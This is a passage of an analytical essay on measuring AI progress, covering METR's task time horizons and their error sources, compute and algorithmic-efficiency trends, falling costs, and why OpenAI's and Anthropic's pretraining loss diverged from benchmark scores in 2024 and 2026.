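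All of these alternative estimates fell inside the published interval, which mostly reflects chance in which tasks are in the suite. But most of them were lower, so 12 hours was probably too high. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its old chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It was the last model METR added to that chart.

### The update of November 2026

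METR published its next version on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite has tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old one. The new suite also has more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement, where models still do worse than people.

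*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. This doubling time falls between January's figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so it isn't evidence of a new acceleration.

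GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a 40-hour week is consistent with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. The model came out about seven months after Opus 4.6, so a horizon starting at 12 hours would have reached about 46 hours at that pace, but only 24 hours at the old pace of doubling every seven months. This is a rough check, since the two figures come from different suites and the starting point was uncertain, but it favours the faster trend. A week is also at the top of Cotra's range, because she had given only a one-in-five chance of a horizon above about 40 hours by the end of the year.

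Some news reports have confused the two trends. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed a doubling about every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is the pace of the newer models. The estimated doubling time has nearly halved since March 2025, but these reports make it seem almost unchanged.

METR's update also uses the METR Capability Index (MCI). Calculating a time horizon requires knowing how long each task takes a human, and timing experts on work that lasts for weeks is slow and expensive. An ability index can in principle do without human times, as the ECI does, which makes it more attractive as tasks get longer. However, its results are in points instead of hours.

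### How reliable are the human times?

METR was already struggling to time long tasks in January. Its January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. The older suite had 14 such tasks, 6 with measured times. METR had only estimated the length of almost all the long tasks it added.

METR calculated that 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of individual experts' times are within a factor of three. A task that METR lists as 16 hours long could easily take 6 hours or 40. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones that METR overestimated, so the errors don't cancel out at the top of the scale. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

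Another error works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who would have taken longest often give up, so the recorded times are too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If both corrections are about right, they roughly cancel for Opus 4.6.

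The growth rate is much more robust than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. But if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. That would shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, which is a serious error for someone deciding what to delegate to a model today.

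ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, the times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows. But the bias would have to be large to matter much. The horizon doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. If the experts on the long tasks were twice as fast as those on the short ones, the horizon would actually have doubled about seven and a half times, making the doubling time about 13% shorter.

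### Is ten times longer always ten times harder?

METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data, using one flexible curve for all 26 models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI models than two-minute ones. Elsewhere it is close to METR's straight line. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold increase.

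Their version predicted results on tasks held back from the fit better than a straight line did, on all twelve measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian say they aren't challenging the exponential growth, and one of their results supports it. Their method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do. METR's chart seems to track ability well, but with the wrong time labels between 2 and 30 minutes. The flat stretch is therefore unlikely to have caused the speed-up that Epoch AI found in METR's data from late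 2024.

They also warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could change again for tasks longer than a day. If month-long tasks were hardly any harder for AI models than week-long ones, a small improvement in ability would raise the horizon from a week to a month, and the chart would show a sharp acceleration. If difficulty instead rose steeply with length, steady progress would look like a slowdown. METR's newest tasks are in this range, so the next few points on its chart will be harder to interpret than the earlier ones, even if every measurement is accurate.

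### Is the growth levelling off?

Exponential growth and the early part of an S-curve look much the same. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the time horizon might already be past the steepest part of an S-curve. They took METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

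h = γ/(1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. In the best fit, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and slowed after that.

An S-curve is at half its final height when growth is fastest. The models released just before and after that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the old suite, so the fitted ceiling must have been around 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models, reached 289 minutes on the same suite. Its interval was wide enough to leave some doubt that the ceiling was too low, but most of that doubt went away with Opus 4.6, whose interval was entirely above five hours. Growth may still follow an S-curve, but its ceiling would have to be higher than the one in this fit.

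The fit went wrong partly because it minimised squared errors in minutes. A 10% error on GPT-5's 138-minute horizon counts about 26 times as much as a 50% error on the original GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon. The curve therefore depended almost entirely on a few models from 2025, whose horizons happened to rise in nearly a straight line. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. METR also argues that until growth visibly slows, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

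Ge and colleagues had a second model, in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. When one technology matures, a newer one can keep the horizon growing, so a series of breakthroughs can look like a single exponential. They estimated that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. This model stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens, so the early 2026 results couldn't refute it.

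Later results count against a plateau. Extending METR's seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives about six hours for mid-2026. Opus 4.6 had roughly twice that in February, and a working week in September would be more than six times the mid-2026 projection. The September figure is second-hand and comes from a new suite, but it would have to be several times too high to fit a plateau that began in July. Ge and colleagues offered their curves as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a forecast, and said that new data should decide. So far, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete has grown faster than both their model and the exponential trend they criticised.

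This test doesn't refute their more general argument, that exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs arrive, because developers may have made some in 2026. A trend line can't show whether that argument is right. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's January data and found that they matched past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

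## How much of the progress do computing power and better algorithms explain?

Developers improve AI models by training them with more computing power and by finding methods that get more out of each operation. If forecasters knew how much each contributes, they could predict progress from its causes instead of extending a past trend. Outsiders can measure the growth of computing power fairly well, at least for the industry as a whole. They estimate the contribution of better methods mostly by subtracting the effect of computing power from total progress, so errors in the compute figures also affect that estimate.

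### What a scaling law predicts

When researchers train models of different sizes with the same methods, pretraining loss follows a regular curve called a scaling law:

L = E + A·C^−α

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs. The term A·C^−α is the part of the loss that more compute can remove.

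Suppose that E is 1, α is 0.15, and a first model has a loss of 2. Each further drop of 0.1 then takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before:

| Loss | Total compute (first model = 1) | Multiple needed for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | |
| 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 1.7 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 1.6 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 102 | 3.4 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining removable loss (29% in this example), so each increase removes less than the one before. If compute grew fivefold every year, the loss would fall by 0.21 in the first year, 0.17 in the second and 0.13 in the third. With steady growth in compute, loss should therefore fall more slowly each year, so something else must explain the recent acceleration at OpenAI, such as better methods or an unusual jump in compute.

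Benchmark scores also have diminishing returns to compute, but on the scale Ho and colleagues built, each equal gain requires multiplying compute by about the same factor. Among models that share their methods and data, capability rises by about 0.39 units for every tenfold increase in training compute. The frontier was gaining 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold increase in compute was equivalent to about eight months of progress.

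### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI tracks computing power in several ways. *Trends in AI* (2026) follows the compute that developers use to train frontier language models. Emberson adds up the capacity of AI chips from all the major designers (*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), while Juniewicz and You count the chips sold in each quarter (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, 2026). Li estimates the capacity for running AI agents (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Josh You reports what two companies spend on compute and infrastructure (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

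| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training frontier language models | 5-fold | Epoch AI |
| Total AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | Emberson |
| Capacity of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | Juniewicz and You |
| Capacity for running agents, over one year | 4.6-fold | Li |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | You |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | You |

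Total capacity has grown faster than quarterly sales partly because sales surged in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will slow towards that rate.

Training compute can't outpace chip production forever. With training compute growing fivefold a year and chip production 2.5-fold, the largest training run's share of the world's new capacity doubles each year. A share of 1% today would reach 100% within seven years. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute is outside the top laboratories, so there is plenty of room for now. These laboratories have expanded faster than the industry by buying a larger share of its compute. Josh You estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

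The capacity for running agents grew much faster than raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold in the same year. How fast a chip generates text depends on how quickly it can move data as well as how quickly it can do arithmetic. A forecast of how many AI agents the world can run would therefore be too low if it were based only on operations per second.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

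If a new model needs a sixth of the compute that last year's methods would have needed to reach the same capability, efficiency has risen sixfold. Nobody retrains every new model with old methods to find out, so Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is the benefit of more compute with the methods held fixed, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's open-weight LLaMA models, each with four sizes trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. They then calculated b for frontier models with known training compute and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

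That figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k means extra compute helps little, so better methods account for more of the observed progress in the calculation. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 result least but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but lacked the data to test this properly.

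Efficiency is what remains after subtracting the effect of training compute, so it includes everything else that raises scores, such as cleaner data, more effective reinforcement learning and any training towards the benchmarks. Reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer. This isn't training compute, so the formula counts the resulting improvement as better methods.

### Why the estimates differ

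Estimates from pretraining loss tend to be lower. Epoch AI's 2024 study of log-perplexity, for example, implied a gain of roughly threefold a year. Pretraining loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, a major source of improvement since 2024, while a benchmark index includes them along with any inflation of the scores. The sixfold estimate is therefore closer to what users would notice, but the loss-based figure is a cleaner measure of progress in pretraining.

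The estimate also depends on which models researchers follow. The sixfold estimate comes from the models that set capability records. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the best methods for their size, they estimated a rate of about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. A company can set a record with mediocre methods by spending heavily on compute, so record-setting models don't always show how good the best methods are.

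Catching up is usually faster still. Suppose a company sets a record using ten times as much compute as the best methods of the day require. If methods improve threefold over the next year, a competitor could match the record with a thirtieth of the compute. Competitors also know that the result is possible, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. A rapid fall in the compute needed to match an old model therefore doesn't mean the frontier is advancing at the same rate.

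### Why the price of a fixed score falls faster

Epoch AI's best-known cost figure measures a different quantity, the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

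The sixfold estimate measures the operations needed to train a model, while the 13-fold estimate measures the dollars needed to run one. Prices also depend on chip costs, the software that serves the model, how much reasoning it generates before answering and the seller's profit margin. If a developer uses distillation, training a huge model and then a small one to imitate it, answers may become ten times cheaper even though the developer used more training compute than before.

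Cheaper hardware explains only a modest part of the fall in the price of AI performance. Roodman and Bye found that this price falls six times as fast as the price of computing, so if computing prices fell at their usual pace, hardware would account for about a sixth of the decline in logarithmic terms. The rest comes from changes in the models and in how companies run and price them.

The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest when models first reach it, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition forces prices down. The rate also varies by subject, from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

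In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so falling prices may partly reflect subsidies from investors. Subsidies can't explain most of the decline. If prices had gone from twice the cost of running the models to half that cost over three years, subsidies would account for a factor of 1.6 a year, leaving a fall of about eightfold.

### Splitting the credit

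Suppose a developer trains with four times as much compute as a year ago, using methods six times as efficient. Last year's methods would have needed 24 times as much compute to reach the same capability, so the developer's effective compute has grown 24-fold. Because the two factors multiply, we compare them by their logarithms. Efficiency contributed ln 6/ln 24 = 1.79/3.18, or 56%, of the growth, and compute contributed the other 44%.

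Comparing the raw growth factors would give inconsistent results. If compute grows 4-fold and efficiency 6-fold each year, they grow 16-fold and 36-fold over two years. Efficiency's share of the sum of the two factors then rises from 60% after one year to 69% after two, although the pace hasn't changed. Its share in logarithms stays at 56%.

Using 13 instead of 6 as the growth factor for efficiency would be a mistake, because the price of running a model is a poor guide to how much compute its developer saved in training. The result is also sensitive to reasonable changes in the inputs. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency sixfold, efficiency's share is 53%. If efficiency grows only threefold, its share drops to 41%.

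*My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress higher, at perhaps 60% or 80% of the total. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 60% share requires efficiency to grow eightfold a year, which is well within the uncertainty, but an 80% share requires 256-fold growth, which is hard to believe. If compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, a sixfold gain in efficiency would be enough for 80%. The plausibility of the 80% share therefore depends heavily on how fast the leading companies' compute is growing, which outsiders may not know.

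### How wrong are outside estimates of compute?

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier therefore used less than a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, an older model.

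Outsiders often estimate compute by guessing a model's size from its price. A common rule of thumb then gives

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. (For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the rule counts only those.) In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov explained how Kaplan's statement had changed an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. The new guess is about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which by the formula gives 7 × 10^25 operations. Cutting the assumed size by less than a third and halving the ratio of tokens to parameters reduced the estimate by a factor of four.

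The number format adds another ambiguity to the totals, because the same chips can do substantially more operations in the same time with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Nesov assumed 8-bit training for the earlier guess and 16-bit training for the new one.

Kaplan's statement doesn't settle how much compute went into Mythos, the larger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had guessed about 10^27 operations, based on Anthropic's total compute. If Mythos were among the models below 10^26, that guess would be at least ten times too high. But Kaplan wrote about "most" of the models released, and Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from the public. Nesov thinks that Mythos and the related Fable models may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

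Mythos's price also suggests that it is an exception. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times more than Opus, which suggests that it is about five times larger. Based on Nesov's new figure for Opus, a model five times larger would need about 4 × 10^26 operations with the same amount of training text, or 2 × 10^27 if the text grew in proportion. Greenblatt's guess is between the two. The price is weak evidence for his guess, since it can also reflect scarce capacity or a larger profit margin, but Kaplan's statement gives no reason to reject it.

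If outside estimates of compute have become more inflated over time, efficiency has improved faster than the standard calculation implies. Suppose the estimates were accurate three years ago and are now four times too high. They would then have overstated the growth in compute by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and a measured sixfold annual gain in efficiency would really be about 9.5-fold. This would fit Kaplan's view that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities.

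### What compute can and cannot forecast

Developers can use a scaling law to predict the loss of a large model from smaller ones trained in the same way. According to Kaplan, loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Outsiders rarely know how a particular model was trained or how much compute went into it, so they can't make the same forecast.

Compute growth is more useful for estimating how a slowdown in chip supply would affect progress. Epoch AI expects that the top companies may hold a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. Their compute growth would then depend more on total chip production. Suppose their training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, while efficiency still grew sixfold. By Ho and colleagues' formula, capability would rise by 0.45 units a year instead of 0.57, which is only about a fifth slower. With no growth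 in training compute, it would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, although their range for this figure is 0.1 to 0.5.

Those figures are probably too optimistic, because researchers need compute to find better methods. They test ideas by training models, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithmic progress has contributed more to recent capabilities. The 56% share in the example therefore isn't the share of progress that would continue if companies stopped buying chips.

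New methods are also impossible to predict from compute growth alone. Ho and colleagues found that a trend line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, probably because reasoning models spread so quickly. Better algorithms can make a model capable even if its training run is small. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years, which complicates any attempt to limit AI by limiting compute.

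## Why did pretraining loss and benchmark scores speed up at different times?

Benchmark scores began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was hardly changing. In early 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but scores kept rising at the same rate. Reinforcement learning explains most of the 2024 mismatch. The 2026 mismatch is harder to explain, and forecasts depend on the explanation, because if the recent fall in loss was a one-off recovery, it is weak evidence about progress in 2027.

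### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested all of them on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. Pachocki wanted to support a proposal for shared limits on loss, and wrote that the decision to publish took some thought because competitors can also use the figures to see where OpenAI stands.

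According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct next token is e^−loss, which was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76. This probability can't reach 100% because some of what programmers write next is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

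Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the released models, leaving out an unreleased one that OpenAI had also plotted. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from about four to ten with other ways of fitting the trend.

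The range is wide because the earlier slope is close to zero. Dividing 0.156 by 0.039 gives a ratio of four, and dividing it by 0.016 gives about ten, although these two estimates of the earlier slope differ by only about 0.02 a year. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, so most of the decline before 2026 came at the start. Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A line that started at GPT-4 would be flatter, and the ratio even higher. The change in slope, about 0.13 a year, is more stable than the ratio, though it too depends on a handful of models and nine months of data.

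### Equal loss, very different scores

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and a comparison of loss with scores on the AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these values for four of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart, which is about 19 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. (Epoch's own index puts o3 at 147, so the choice of version matters little.) GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3.

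*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Some of the gap also comes from the extra computing o3 uses when it answers, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Pretraining loss doesn't measure either effect, and Pachocki notes that even writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower the loss.

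Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal pretraining losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). ECI scores began rising faster in 2024, but OpenAI's pretraining losses show no matching change because the gains came mostly after pretraining.

### How large should the break in 2026 have been?

Reinforcement learning explains how scores can rise while loss is flat, but not why scores didn't speed up once loss began to fall quickly. METR finds no break at that time in either the ECI or its own index, the MCI. The shape of the scales can't be the reason, since stretching a scale smoothly doesn't remove a sharp bend in a trend.

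It also matters little that the loss record covers only OpenAI while the ECI frontier covers all companies. OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 155 in December 2025 to 166 in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. That is almost exactly the old pace, even though OpenAI's loss was falling faster in those months than at any time since GPT-4.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model, gives a rough idea of how much faster the scores should have risen. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score 10 points higher. After February 2026, loss fell 0.134 a year faster than before, which at that rate would have added 48 points a year to OpenAI's scores. That is surely an overestimate, because GPT-4.5 was a later model and probably had other improvements. But even if lower loss accounted for only a quarter of GPT-4.5's lead, the faster fall would have added 12 points a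 year to the usual 14. GPT-6 Astra would then have scored about seven points above the trend line in September, whereas it actually scored one point above.

The two strongest models of November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were three to six points above the line, depending on how we correct for Epoch's change of method. A speed-up of 30% to 60% since February would put them there, so the ECI may be starting to show a small break.

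Saturated benchmarks could hide part of a larger speedup. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra already scores close to 100% on three benchmarks, so they can't record much further improvement. But METR's tasks include open-ended ones that models haven't mastered, and the MCI shows no break either.

### Do models differ in how well they use extra tokens?

Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December. METR reviews its research notes less than its reports, and they don't necessarily represent its views. According to Techkoll, the three researchers think models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how much they gain from writing more tokens. A model that makes good use of ten thousand tokens of working could beat one that predicts each token better but whose reasoning goes wrong after a few hundred. The ECI and MCI let models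 write at length, so both abilities raise scores on them, but only the first lowers pretraining loss. According to METR, the balance between the two abilities has varied over time across OpenAI's models.

This explanation fits 2024 easily, because reasoning models were the first that developers trained to reason at length. For 2026, if loss had begun falling quickly but scores were rising no faster, it also requires that the gains from using extra tokens slowed at about the same time.

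In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the base-model losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of its progress came without lower loss (the 95% range is 35% to 75%). The other half, about 6 points a year, came with lower loss. If falling loss had added as much at OpenAI in 2026, the gains from everything else would have had to shrink from about 14 points a year to about 8 for the total rate of improvement to stay the same.

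The drop is large but believable. OpenAI may have moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, or it may have used up the easiest gains from reasoning by 2026. No public figures show whether it did either.

Some of the improvement in pretraining may have shortened models' answers instead of raising their scores. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a coding index while using a third as many tokens. On the broader Intelligence Index, it matched Sol with fewer tokens. A model that predicts each token better may need less working to reach the same answer, but this doesn't raise its score on an index that doesn't limit output length. Developers can also train a model to be brief, so better pretraining may not be the cause of the saving.

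WeirdML offers a way to test METR's hypothesis because it limits attempts and tools, which leaves models fewer ways to benefit from long outputs. Epoch AI found no acceleration on it in 2024. If METR is right, progress on tests like this should have sped up in 2026, when the base models improved. Epoch published its analysis in April, which was too early to tell whether that had happened.

### Two years of delayed gains

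In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a less exotic explanation for the fall in loss. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then did a few larger training runs with computing power it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for another large run, since outsiders think these take three to four months.

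OpenAI's loss record fits this account well. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, have similar losses. OpenAI therefore went 14 months without releasing a model that clearly improved on its best pretraining, but its benchmark scores rose by about 25 points over the same period.

A long pause could also make the recovery unusually steep. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times as much compute 4 times as efficient. A company that had gone two years without a successful scale-up could have accumulated several such methods without seeing their full benefit.

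If gw is right, the slope since February is a poor guide to the underlying pace. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 in late 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice METR's slope before the break and about a quarter of its slope afterwards.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the default explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out of its November analysis. The criticism seems fair. The account has a gap of its own, however, since it explains when loss fell and not why scores failed to respond. It works best together with METR's hypothesis. OpenAI would have relied on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning while pretraining was stuck, and pretraining would have taken over part of the work in 2026 as those gains slowed. This combination fits the public evidence better than any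 single explanation, although the slowdown in the other gains remains an assumption.

### Could the bend be a measurement artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

One concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected its loss figures for the change. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens a text is split into. If the old tokenizer splits a piece of code into 1,000 tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 adds up to 910. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 950 longer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 adds up to only 859. GPT-4o would then be about 6% better at predicting the code, even though the two averages are almost the same.

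In this example, the graph leaves out an improvement of about 0.045. Spread over the three years before February 2026, it would raise the earlier slope from 0.022 to about 0.037 per year and lower the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one from seven to about four. The speed-up would be smaller but would not disappear. A second change of tokenizer in 2026 could have caused a single drop in loss, but not a decline that continued over several models.

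OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. This makes each loss less precise but is unlikely to have created the bend, because OpenAI tested every model on the same code. A sample that happened to be easy would have lowered all the losses together.

The content of the test set is a more serious problem. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they should predict code better even if they are no better at predicting anything else. Ivanov checked this for open-weight models by measuring loss on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the main result hardly depended on which one Ivanov used. This weakens the objection, but OpenAI's test set is narrower than any of these. If OpenAI had trained its 2026 models on more of its own code, they would predict the rest of that code better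 without necessarily being better programmers.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better methods made it only 3.7 times more efficient. They compared the models on benchmarks because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives adjusting the share of code in the training mix as an example of unglamorous work that may still produce gains. The bend in pretraining loss probably isn't just an artefact, but a change in the data could easily have made loss improve faster than general ability did.

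### What Anthropic's curve adds

If OpenAI's test set alone caused the bend, other companies' losses shouldn't show one. In an update to its November post, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. We would expect this if OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and Anthropic's hadn't.

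The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Loss and capability improved together in at least the November model, which had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a markedly higher capability score than Fable 5.2.

A lower loss curve doesn't show that one company's models are better than the other's, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code, so the same model could score 0.7 on one company's test set and 0.9 on the other's. Different tokenizers also make the losses harder to compare, as in the example above.

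oaoage reports that only the slopes are comparable, and even they need care. A fall of 0.1 may be a bigger achievement on one test set than on another, because the sets differ in how much of the text is predictable at all. It is safer to compare the dates of the bends and how much each curve steepened relative to its own past. The second comparison can still mislead when one curve started out nearly flat. Suppose that two losses on the same scale both began to fall faster by 0.13 a year. If one had been falling by 0.02 a year and the other by 0.08, the first sped up 7.5-fold and the second only 2.6-fold.

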